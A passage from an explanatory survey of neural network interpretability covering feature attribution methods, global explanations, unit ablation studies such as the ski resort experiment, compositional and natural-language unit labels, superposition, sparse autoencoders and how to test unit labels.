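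The paper's simplest test uses a function that returns X₁ + X₂ if X₆ is at most 0, and X₃ + X₄ otherwise. All the features are independent and lie between −1 and 1. For an input with X₆ below 0, changing X₃ alone has no effect on the output. But SHAP also averages over cases where X₆ is unknown, so it gives X₃ a value of X₃/4 and X₁ a value of 3X₁/4. If X₁ is 0.2 and X₃ is 0.8, the inactive feature X₃ gets 0.20 and the active feature X₁ gets only 0.15. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked features were the active ones, for this function and two more complex ones.

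| Method | Linear pieces | Non-linear pieces | Pieces with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| Global version, without groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The functions were made of separate regions, which suits R-LOCO. On two real datasets, the researchers instead hid the top-ranked features and measured the loss of accuracy. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On Californian house prices, it did best for the top three features, and another regional method did slightly better after that. Grouping SHAP values did no better than ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data, so the result depends on which values the method groups.

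The paper also gives a case in which R-LOCO's groups fail. The function returns X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. Squared error ignores signs, so inputs from the two regions have identical lists, and no clustering algorithm could separate them. Adding the signed differences to the lists solves the problem. R-LOCO also compares newly trained models and needs only a fixed table of inputs and predictions, so it can't reveal what the original model does on inputs outside that table.

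### When the global problem is easier

All these methods start from local explanations, but *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) describes a case where a global explanation is easier to find than a local one. The paper defines an explanation as a small set of features, K. The *local relevance* of K is the probability that a random input with the same values for K as the explained input gets the same label. Its *global relevance* is the average of this probability over all inputs. If K is {income, debt}, for example, a global relevance of 0.9 means that two random applicants with the same income and debt get the same decision 90% of the time.

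For AND, with all four inputs equally likely, the relevance of different sets is as follows.

| Features in K | Local relevance at input 10 | Global relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

Adding a feature can lower the local relevance, as x₁ does here, but never the global relevance. This makes the global problem better suited to a greedy search, which adds one feature at a time. Koriche and Bounia cite a result by Bassan and colleagues for a fixed dataset whose features are treated as independent. In that setting, a greedy search can find a global explanation whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, but no efficient algorithm can guarantee this for local explanations.

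Koriche and Bounia extend the comparison to all possible inputs. They code the labels as −1 and 1 and average them within each group of inputs that share the same values for K. W is the average of the squares of these group averages, and the global relevance is (1 + W)/2. For AND with K = {x₁}, the average label is −1 when x₁ is off and 0 when it is on, so W is 0.5 and the relevance is 0.75. Their algorithm estimates W for many sets at once from the function's largest Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly the label depends on particular combinations of features. Its running time grows manageably with the total number of features but very quickly with the size of K.

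On small neural networks for nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, the new algorithm found the best possible set of features in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a greedy search. The greedy sets were nearly as good, with relevance never more than 0.018 below the best, and the greedy search took less than a second. The new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes to find sets of five features on five of the datasets. Its main advantage was on artificial functions like the exactly-one model, where the greedy search usually failed because no feature helps until the others are known.

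The guarantee was weak in these tests, because it allowed the relevance to be as much as 0.35 below the best, and relevance can't be lower than 0.5. It also assumes that features are independent. For COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, the best set of three features was whether a defendant was over 31, whether they were under 25, and whether they had more than two prior offences. Treating the two age features as independent means the average includes defendants who are both over 31 and under 25. Even with this assumption, two defendants who matched on all three features got different predictions 14% of the time.

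Global explanations that allow no exceptions are much harder to verify. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies conditions that every input in a class must meet. If a lender's model approves only men, being male is a necessary condition for approval. Checking such a condition is easy for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. For a network with several layers, it is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method is known that works for every network. With n binary features there are 2^n possible inputs, and a single exception among them makes the condition false. A random sample can easily miss that exception. Koriche and Bounia's problem is easier because a few exceptions barely change an average.

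### What no summary of explanations contains

Rare behaviour can disappear from a summary even when the sample includes it. A feature that changes the output by 1 for one input in 10,000, and has no effect on the rest, has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.0001. SpRAy might put such an input in a group of its own, but no way of combining explanations will reveal the behaviour if the dataset contains no such input.

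Interactions are easier to recover, but the summary can become very long. If it reported a score for every pair or triple of features, 100 features would require 161,700 scores for the triples alone. Koriche and Bounia's sets can identify features that matter together, but they don't show how the model combines them. For example, AND and OR have the same global relevance for every set of features when all inputs are equally likely.

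Even a large collection of explanations does not describe the model's internal steps. The two networks that compute AND, one by multiplying and the other by adding, have identical SHAP values at every input, so any summary of those values is identical too. LRP and CAM use a network's activations but reduce them to scores for pixels or regions of the image. To find out which steps a network uses, researchers have to examine its units and change their activations.

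## Experiments that remove or activate units

Network Dissection labels a unit based only on correlation, so the network may not use the unit for anything. Suppose the network in the ski resort example has a third unit that is active only on trees, and its weight is 0 for both "ski resort" and "glacier". Network Dissection would label it "tree", but a total activation of 3 would add 3 × 0 = 0 to each class score. In a deep network, many layers follow a unit, so researchers can't read its influence from a single weight. Instead, they change its activation and rerun the network.

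### What ablation can show

*Ablation* sets a unit's output to a fixed value, usually zero, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If accuracy falls, researchers usually conclude that the network was using the unit.

That conclusion is less secure if the unit rarely produces the fixed value. Suppose a unit's output is always between 5 and 7. Setting it to 0 removes the information in those differences, but it also gives the later layers an input unlike any they had in training, and this could cause most of the damage. Setting it to its average, 6, seems safer in this example, but averages are not safer in every network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared the two options on image networks and found that averages did more damage than zeros, possibly because the networks used ReLU, which makes zero a common output.

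A unit may matter even if removing it doesn't reduce accuracy, because other units can carry the same information. Suppose two units both respond to trees and the next layer computes the OR of their outputs. Removing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters, much as LIME with a narrow kernel does for OR.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation can show that a trained network depends on a unit, but not that a network has to learn such a unit to do well. This is because training adjusted every other weight with the unit present.

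### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond mainly to one class are more important than other units. They defined a unit's *class selectivity* as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

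The researchers ablated units one at a time in three networks and measured how much the loss on test images increased. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. For a network trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to increase the loss less. This negative correlation came mostly from early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in a summary for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with confusing responses.

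Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They also removed single units, but they measured the accuracy of each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

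Both findings can be true because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 50 points in one class lowers the average by only 50/365, or 0.14 points. Removing a unit lowers the average more if every class loses 0.2 points, even though no single class changes much. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier result, since removing their more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but they also found that it reduced accuracy more in the worst-affected class.

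The largest of 365 changes can be big partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units, which damaged the worst-affected class less than removing single units did. They also tested whether a unit's concept scores could predict which class its removal would damage most. A simple classifier trained on three networks was right for 38.7% of the units in two others, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

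Leavitt and Morcos then tested whether networks need class-selective units. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. On CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, and accuracy fell by only about 2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a milder reduction raised accuracy by over 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. They also checked that, in the penalised networks, selectivity had not just moved from single units into mixtures of units.

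Networks can therefore learn to classify images with very little class selectivity. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results, because their networks trained without such a penalty and came to depend on their selective units. Class selectivity also differs from matching a concept. A unit that detects snow perfectly may have only modest class selectivity because it is active for ski resorts, glaciers and igloos. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not apply to units selective for features instead of classes.

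### The ski resort experiment

In 2020, Bau and colleagues combined unit labels with ablation. They removed, one at a time, each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier, and ranked them by how much their removal harmed the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

They then removed whole groups of units without retraining the network. They ranked the units on training photographs but measured the effects of removal on held-out photographs, so a unit that ranked highly by luck would not exaggerate the result.

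| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could barely recognise ski resorts without these 20 units. When all the other units were removed instead, it recognised ski resorts almost as well as before but could hardly classify anything else. Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

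This is strong evidence that the network uses its snow, mountain, house and tree units to recognise ski resorts. Removing the 20 units must also have reduced accuracy on other classes, because a fall of 0.7 points in overall accuracy is equivalent to about 256 points in a single class, and ski resorts could account for at most 100 of them. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes tended to match their concepts best.

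The experiment does not show how the units combine. Snow and mountains might each add to the score separately, or the network might need both. To find out, researchers would have to test every combination of the units, and there are 16 combinations for the top four units and more than a million for the top 20. The units' outputs also pass through three fully connected layers, which the experiment did not examine. The accuracy figures also do not show what the network mistakes a ski resort for when its snow unit is removed.

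Bau and colleagues found further evidence by altering images rather than units. They changed a picture of a ski resort so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a bedroom. Activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those already identified as important to the original class and the new one.

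### Removing and adding objects in generated images

Ablating units in an image generator has a visible effect, so researchers can see what the units contribute to the picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, measured this effect by forcing a set of units on and then off:

effect on object c = average area of c with the units on − average area of c with the units off

For each kind of object, they used this measure to choose 20 of the 512 units in one layer. In generated conference rooms, removing the chosen units erased most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. The researchers suggested the generator had learned that a conference room always has chairs. Another possible explanation is that 20 units were too few. In a generator of dining rooms, 31 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables.

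Ablation can also improve the images a generator produces. Bau and colleagues looked through the images that most activated each unit and picked out 20 units associated with visible flaws, which took about ten minutes. Removing these units improved the Fréchet Inception Distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. This distance measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones.

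The 2020 study also removed the 20 units that best matched trees from a generator of outdoor church scenes, which eliminated 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images. Buildings stayed in place, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Almost half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also help produce trees, just as the kitchen generator could produce windows while its window unit was inactive.

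Bau and colleagues also activated 20 door units at different positions in the church scenes. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style matched the building. The same activations almost never produced a door in trees or in the sky. The effect of the door units therefore depends on the context, which a label such as "door" leaves out.

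In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues followed the effect of inserting a door through the generator's later layers. The change in activations grew until the twelfth layer, and it affected the final layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. This helps locate where the door units interact with their surroundings, but the researchers could not explain how the generator suppresses a door in the sky.

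### Interventions in newer networks

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that carefully chosen groups of units affect particular outputs. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing class-specific neurons from a general-purpose audio model hurt performance on those classes more than removing the same number of random neurons. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports a larger effect in vision transformers, where removing groups of connected units lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for random groups.

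*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a controlled test on a model that solves puzzles by placing digits in cells. The test used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. The researchers set the neurons for one of these cells to their average values. The correct digit's raw score for that cell fell by 11.4, and its probability fell by 0.59. The score for the other cell, which served as the control, rose by only 0.66. Effects this specific may be easier to find in a puzzle with exact rules than in photographs.

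Switching off neurons worked less well in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that switching off 23 "Van Gogh" neurons removed the painter's style but also affected unrelated concepts. The model could still generate dogs after the researchers switched off all 14 neurons they had identified for "dog".

Many recent studies change *sparse features* instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is a feature that corresponds to a direction in the layer. Researchers can reduce one feature, convert the list back into activations, and run the rest of the model. Because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activations perfectly, researchers also add back its original error to avoid changing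 anything else.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used this method on vision transformers. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in a model that labels regions of an image, the model relabeled the sandy regions as "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels of other regions barely changed. However, they relied mainly on selected examples and had to search for suitable features by hand.

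*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found much weaker effects in a network that identifies aircraft. Blurring the image regions where selected features were active reduced the evidence for the predicted class more than blurring random regions did. But suppressing the features themselves had much smaller effects and never changed the prediction. The network used these regions but evidently did not depend on any one of the features to do so.

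Redundancy probably causes such weak effects. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing a readable unit from a language model barely changed the predicted next word, because training had spread the same information over many units. The paper recommends removing the whole direction that carries a feature, since removing units one by one understates the feature's importance.

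Removing activity associated with a class does not always harm that class most. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) studied activation patterns correlated with particular classes in a vision transformer. In the deeper half of the network, removing these patterns harmed other classes more than the classes they were correlated with. Some of the patterns may therefore count against the class they accompany, so a label based on correlation could suggest the wrong direction of influence.

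An intervention also can't confirm that a label names the right property. If a unit labelled "snow" responds to any large white area, removing it would still make the model worse at recognizing ski resorts. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) makes this point about sparse features and proposes turning the altered activations back into an image, so that researchers can see what changed. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) instead looks for the parts of the input that make a feature active. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth turned out to need the eyes and nose as well.

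## How well one label describes a unit

Network Dissection gives each unit a single label from a fixed list, chosen by IoU. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces several biases. The method can't find a concept that is missing from Broden, and some concepts are hard to name, such as the corner of a room. A concept can also be narrower than the labels. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools gets a low score for "chair", because most parts of most chairs don't activate it. The method also misses groups of units that represent a concept jointly.

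Later studies raised two further problems. The label describes only a unit's strongest activations, and a unit may respond to several unrelated things.

### Formulas instead of single words

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) labels each unit with a logical formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, a unit that responds mainly to water that isn't blue could be labelled "water AND NOT blue". The formula covers a region of each image, and the score is still the IoU between that region and the unit's mask.

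| Formula | Pixels covered | Pixels shared with the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 3,000 | 400 | 400/3,600 = 0.11 |
| water OR river | 4,000 | 600 | 600/4,400 = 0.14 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 2,500 | 550 | 550/2,950 = 0.19 |

The last step removes 50 shared pixels but also 1,450 pixels where the unit was inactive, so the score rises. Mu and Andreas found this formula for a real unit in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, where the score rose only slightly, from 0.14 for "water" to 0.16 for the whole formula.

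More than 1,000 concepts can form too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use *beam search*, which extends each of the ten best formulas so far with one more concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. Across the units in the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit's single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula reached 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields. The unit responded to sports grounds in general, so "bullring" was much too narrow.

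The average gain of 68% overstates the improvement somewhat. Raising the limit on formula length keeps every shorter formula available, so the best score cannot fall. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) warns that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. The final scores are also still low. If the mask and the formula's region were the same size, each would share 11% of its pixels with the other at an IoU of 0.059, and 18% at 0.099.

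Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it may discard a concept that scores badly alone but would have been useful in a longer formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given length, under the usual restrictions on how concepts combine. It calculates limits on how well formulas that start with each partial formula could score. For example, if "water" shares 40 pixels with the mask in one image and "river" shares 30, then "water OR river" shares between 40 and 70. If the highest possible score is no better than the best found so far, the algorithm skips every formula that starts that way.

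They found that 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available when the concepts overlapped, so conclusions drawn from a formula's exact wording may be unreliable. But finding the formula with the highest IoU doesn't solve the problem of missing concepts.

### Descriptions without a fixed list

Mu and Andreas's results show how much the vocabulary matters. One unit had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These things all have vertical rails, but Broden has no label for vertical rails. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. For 28 of the 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection, and a person had to look at the images to see the pattern.

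*CoSy* (2024), a paper on testing unit labels, points out that formulas also require images in which someone has already outlined the concepts. Two methods from 2022 avoid this requirement.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit. MILAN represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. It then looks for the description d with the highest value of

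log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of marked images, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit. Subtracting the second term penalises vague phrases. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 given the images and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.15 and 0.001. With natural logarithms and λ at 0.2, the value used in the paper, "animals" scores −1.01 and "grass near animals" scores −0.52, so MILAN selects the more specific phrase.

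Both probabilities come from models trained on about 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 units. In each test, MILAN was trained without one network's units, and its descriptions of those units were then compared with human descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Across four networks, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and logical formulas 0.01 to 0.03.

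This comparison favours MILAN because it was trained on the same kind of human descriptions it was scored against, and a string of ANDs and ORs looks nothing like them. The people who wrote the descriptions also saw only each unit's top images, as did the raters of Network Dissection's labels. MILAN made some odd mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes and missing the cupcakes for a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes. The paper describes the comparison as a sanity check rather than direct evidence that MILAN is reliable. In a more practical test, the researchers used the descriptions to find units sensitive to text in images, where the text was a spurious feature. Deleting those units made the classifier more robust.

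*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units without needing human descriptions of them. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to score how well each word in any list the user supplies fits each image. It then averages the unit's activation map for each image and picks the word whose scores follow those averages most closely. Suppose a unit's averages on three photographs are 9, 6 and 0. If CLIP's scores are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for "snow" and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for "beach", the label is "snow". But averaging discards where in the image the unit was active, so if dogs always appear on lawns, the method can't distinguish a response to the dog from a response to the grass.

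*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps both the locations and the formulas. A model, rather than human annotators, outlines the concepts, and users can add or remove concepts after seeing the first results. The labels therefore depend on how accurately the model outlines each concept, a weakness the 2020 version of Network Dissection already had.

### What weaker activations respond to

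Most of these methods use only a unit's highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead divided the non-zero activations of each unit in the last layer of a ResNet-18 into five ranges with a clustering algorithm, then searched for the best three-concept formula for each range.

| Activation range | Average IoU of the best formula | Units with an unspecialised label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
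| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

An *unspecialised* label is one that fits almost any image, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found that untrained networks produce such labels in every range, so these labels are not evidence of what a network has learned. Yet the lowest range has the highest IoU, which is possible because large regions overlap by chance. If a mask covers 30% of all pixels and a formula covers 60%, their expected IoU is 0.25 even if they are unrelated. Scores are therefore comparable only when their masks and concepts are similar in size.

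The labels were more informative above the lowest ranges. In many units, moderate activations matched general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones matched more specific objects. One unit responded to streets, in more specific settings at higher activations. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. A label for only the highest range would omit what a unit responds to in the others, and preliminary experiments by La Rosa and colleagues suggested that the network uses several ranges in its decisions.

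### Concepts spread over several units

Even a complete description of one unit can miss a concept that several units represent together. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer units than the number of concepts a network may need. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 units, while Broden alone has 1,197 concepts.

Network Dissection looks for a concept that matches a single unit, while Net2Vec learns a weight for every unit in the layer to detect a given concept. At each position, Net2Vec adds up the weights of the units that are above their thresholds and predicts that the concept is present if the total is positive. For "dog", a head unit might have a weight of 1, a fur unit 0.5 and a grass unit −0.8. A position where only the fur unit is active then counts as dog, but one where both the fur and grass units are active does not.

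Fong and Vedaldi compared these combinations with the best single unit for each concept, using images held out from training. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination outlined the concept at least as well as the single unit for 75.7% of concepts, and detected whether an image contained it at least as well for 88.1%. Most of the exceptions were tiny objects or concepts with few training examples. Outlining was best with about eight units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

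The best single unit for "dog" or "train" also missed the object completely in many images, because its activation never reached the threshold. The overall IoU doesn't show these failures because it pools all the images. Fong and Vedaldi therefore recommend showing examples from the whole range of scores instead of only the images that activate a unit most.

Many units contributed to several concepts. One unit was among the best matches for sheep, horses and cows, and appeared to respond to the torsos of farm animals. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15% of units were each the best match for at least 20 concepts.

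These results show that a combination of units often carries more information about a concept than any single unit does. Fong and Vedaldi learned the combination's weights themselves, so the results don't show that the network uses the units in that combination. TCAV also represents a concept as a direction in a layer, but it then measures how moving in that direction affects a class score.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

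A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is *polysemantic*. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and found that 31% were polysemantic at their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five activation ranges and found that about 85% were polysemantic. They counted a unit as polysemantic unless its labels in every range were related, so some increase was inevitable. They caution that these judgements are subjective.

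One possible reason for polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. For example, a layer with four units can represent six concepts by activating a different pair of units for each, so each unit responds to three concepts.

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
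| Snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chairlift | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can detect snow by adding units 1 and 2, subtracting 1, and replacing a negative result with zero. This gives 1 for snow and 0 for each of the other concepts. But if snow and a lamp appear together, all four units are active, and the detectors for all six concepts return 1. Because of this interference, superposition works best when few of the concepts appear at the same time. Its advantage is that a layer can represent many more concepts than it has units, since 512 units form 130,816 possible pairs.

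No single word fits unit 1, which is active for snow, chairlifts and trees. The formula "snow OR chairlift OR tree" correctly describes when it is active, but not how the network distinguishes the three, which depends on pairs of units. If a real layer works like this, single units are the wrong things to label. The rotation experiment does not rule this out, because it compared units with random directions rather than with the best directions.

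Sparse autoencoders, which researchers also used in the intervention experiments, search for better directions automatically. In a standard version, training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the feature values)

The second term encourages the autoencoder to describe each input with few features. In the example, snow produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). With one feature per unit, the autoencoder needs two values of 1, which add up to 2. If it has a feature for the snow direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), it needs only one value, 1.41. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is lower with the snow feature.

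The evidence that sparse autoencoders work in practice is mixed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that the features they learn can be easier to interpret than neurons. However, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

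These findings are compatible because a feature can be easy to name and still be less useful for a particular task than the original activations. The penalty favors short descriptions of a layer's activations, and the shortest one may not match the quantities that the next layer uses. Someone also still has to name each feature a sparse autoencoder finds and check the name.

### How to test a label

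*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) argues that a label should let people predict which inputs strongly activate a unit. A label can fail this standard by being too narrow or too broad. For example, "snow" is too narrow for a polysemantic unit that chairlifts also activate, and "bird" is too broad for a unit that responds only to birds in flight.

Researchers have used many scores to judge labels. Some can't detect that a label is too narrow, and others can't detect that it is too broad. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on ten images of flamingos and 0 on 9,990 images of other things. The table compares the correct label with one that fits only five of the flamingo images and one that fits all ten plus ten other images.

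| Score | Correct label | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of activating images that fit the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision: share of images fitting the label that activate the unit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy: share of all images for which the label predicts correctly | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Difference in average activation between images that fit the label and those that don't | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
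| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU clearly penalises both mistakes. Accuracy barely changes because nearly all the images neither activate the unit nor fit the label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. One removes half of a correct label's matches at random, and the other adds random matches until there are twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They tried 18 scores on units from vision and language models, and counted a score as passing if it fell for more than 90% of units in every test. Only five passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

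Passing such a test doesn't make a score sufficient, but failing one is a serious flaw, and some common ways of checking labels fail. Asking people whether a label fits a unit's top images measures only recall. When Oikarinen and colleagues doubled the number of matches for each label, recall didn't fall for any unit. So we can't tell from crowd workers' votes whether Network Dissection's labels were too broad. Mixing top images with random ones has a similar weakness, because the mixture contains far more activating images than an ordinary sample would.

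*CoSy* and similar methods generate images from a label and check whether they activate the unit more than other images do, so researchers can test any phrase without a labelled dataset. However, Oikarinen and colleagues show that the scores available to such methods can't reliably detect labels that are too narrow. In the superposition example, generated pictures of snow would activate unit 1 strongly, so the label "snow" would pass even though the unit responds just as strongly to chairlifts and trees.

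Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose correct labels they knew, such as the output units of a classifier. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall. They suggest that IoU loses useful information by treating every activation as either on or off. This test is easier than labelling a hidden unit, which may have no short label that is correct.

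### Whether labels predict activity

IoU passes both tests, so Network Dissection uses a sound score, but that doesn't show that its labels are good predictions. La Rosa and colleagues give the most direct figures on this, again for the last layer of ResNet-18. In the table, "active" means in the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, and the percentages are averages over units.

| Measure | Single labels from Network Dissection | Three-concept formulas |
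|---|---|---|
| Share of active pixels that the label covers | 14% | 15% |
| Share of the label's pixels where the unit is active | 15% | 18% |
| Share of images with the labelled concept where the unit is active on it | 58% | 53% |

About 15% of the pixels with the right label activate the unit, compared with about 0.5% of all pixels. This roughly 30-fold difference is a strong association, but the label still doesn't reliably predict whether the unit will respond. Only about one in seven of the pixels where the unit is active has the label. Describing the unit with a formula of three concepts instead of one label helps surprisingly little.

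These figures may overstate how well the labels fit new inputs, because they appear to come from the same images the researchers used to choose the labels. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on different data. AI Frontiers describes an example from 2021 in which researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, a language model. In another dataset, the neuron responded most to entirely different kinds of sentences.

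### Whether labelled parts add up

The article in AI Frontiers argues that better labels won't be enough to understand a whole model, because neural networks are complex systems in which countless components have weak, non-linear effects on one another. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and a similar approach to networks would probably fail, according to the article. Much like Lillicrap and Kording, it also argues that if a short description could capture terabytes of weights, a much smaller model should have been possible. A summary would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie.

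The article supports this argument with a list of disappointing results. In one, researchers spent months finding the components that the language model Chinchilla used for a single task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components explained less of what the model did.

Others are more hopeful. The article cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that researchers might achieve an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The weaker form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory optimism is a more cautious version of this hope.

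The argument from size is strong against any explanation short enough to remember, but weaker against a long one that people consult a piece at a time. Engineers can work on a large program without remembering all of it. But a long explanation works only if each piece is accurate, because errors add up. If a prediction depended on 20 units and each label had an independent 90% chance of being right for that input, all 20 would be right only about 12% of the time.

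Some of the evidence is also weaker than the article suggests. The article dismisses saliency maps because some of them failed the randomisation tests, but others passed, and a failure can have other causes. It prefers representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of treating single neurons as the basic parts, and uses those patterns to change a model's behaviour. But researchers who call such a pattern "honesty" still have to show that the name is neither too narrow nor too broad, and that it holds on inputs they haven't tried.

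The two sides agree more about partial explanations than about complete ones. The ski resort experiment identified 20 units that a network needed for one class, which is useful even if nobody can explain the other 364 classes. It would not satisfy someone who needs a guarantee about rare inputs, because the labels are least reliable for those inputs and may leave out how a unit responds to them.
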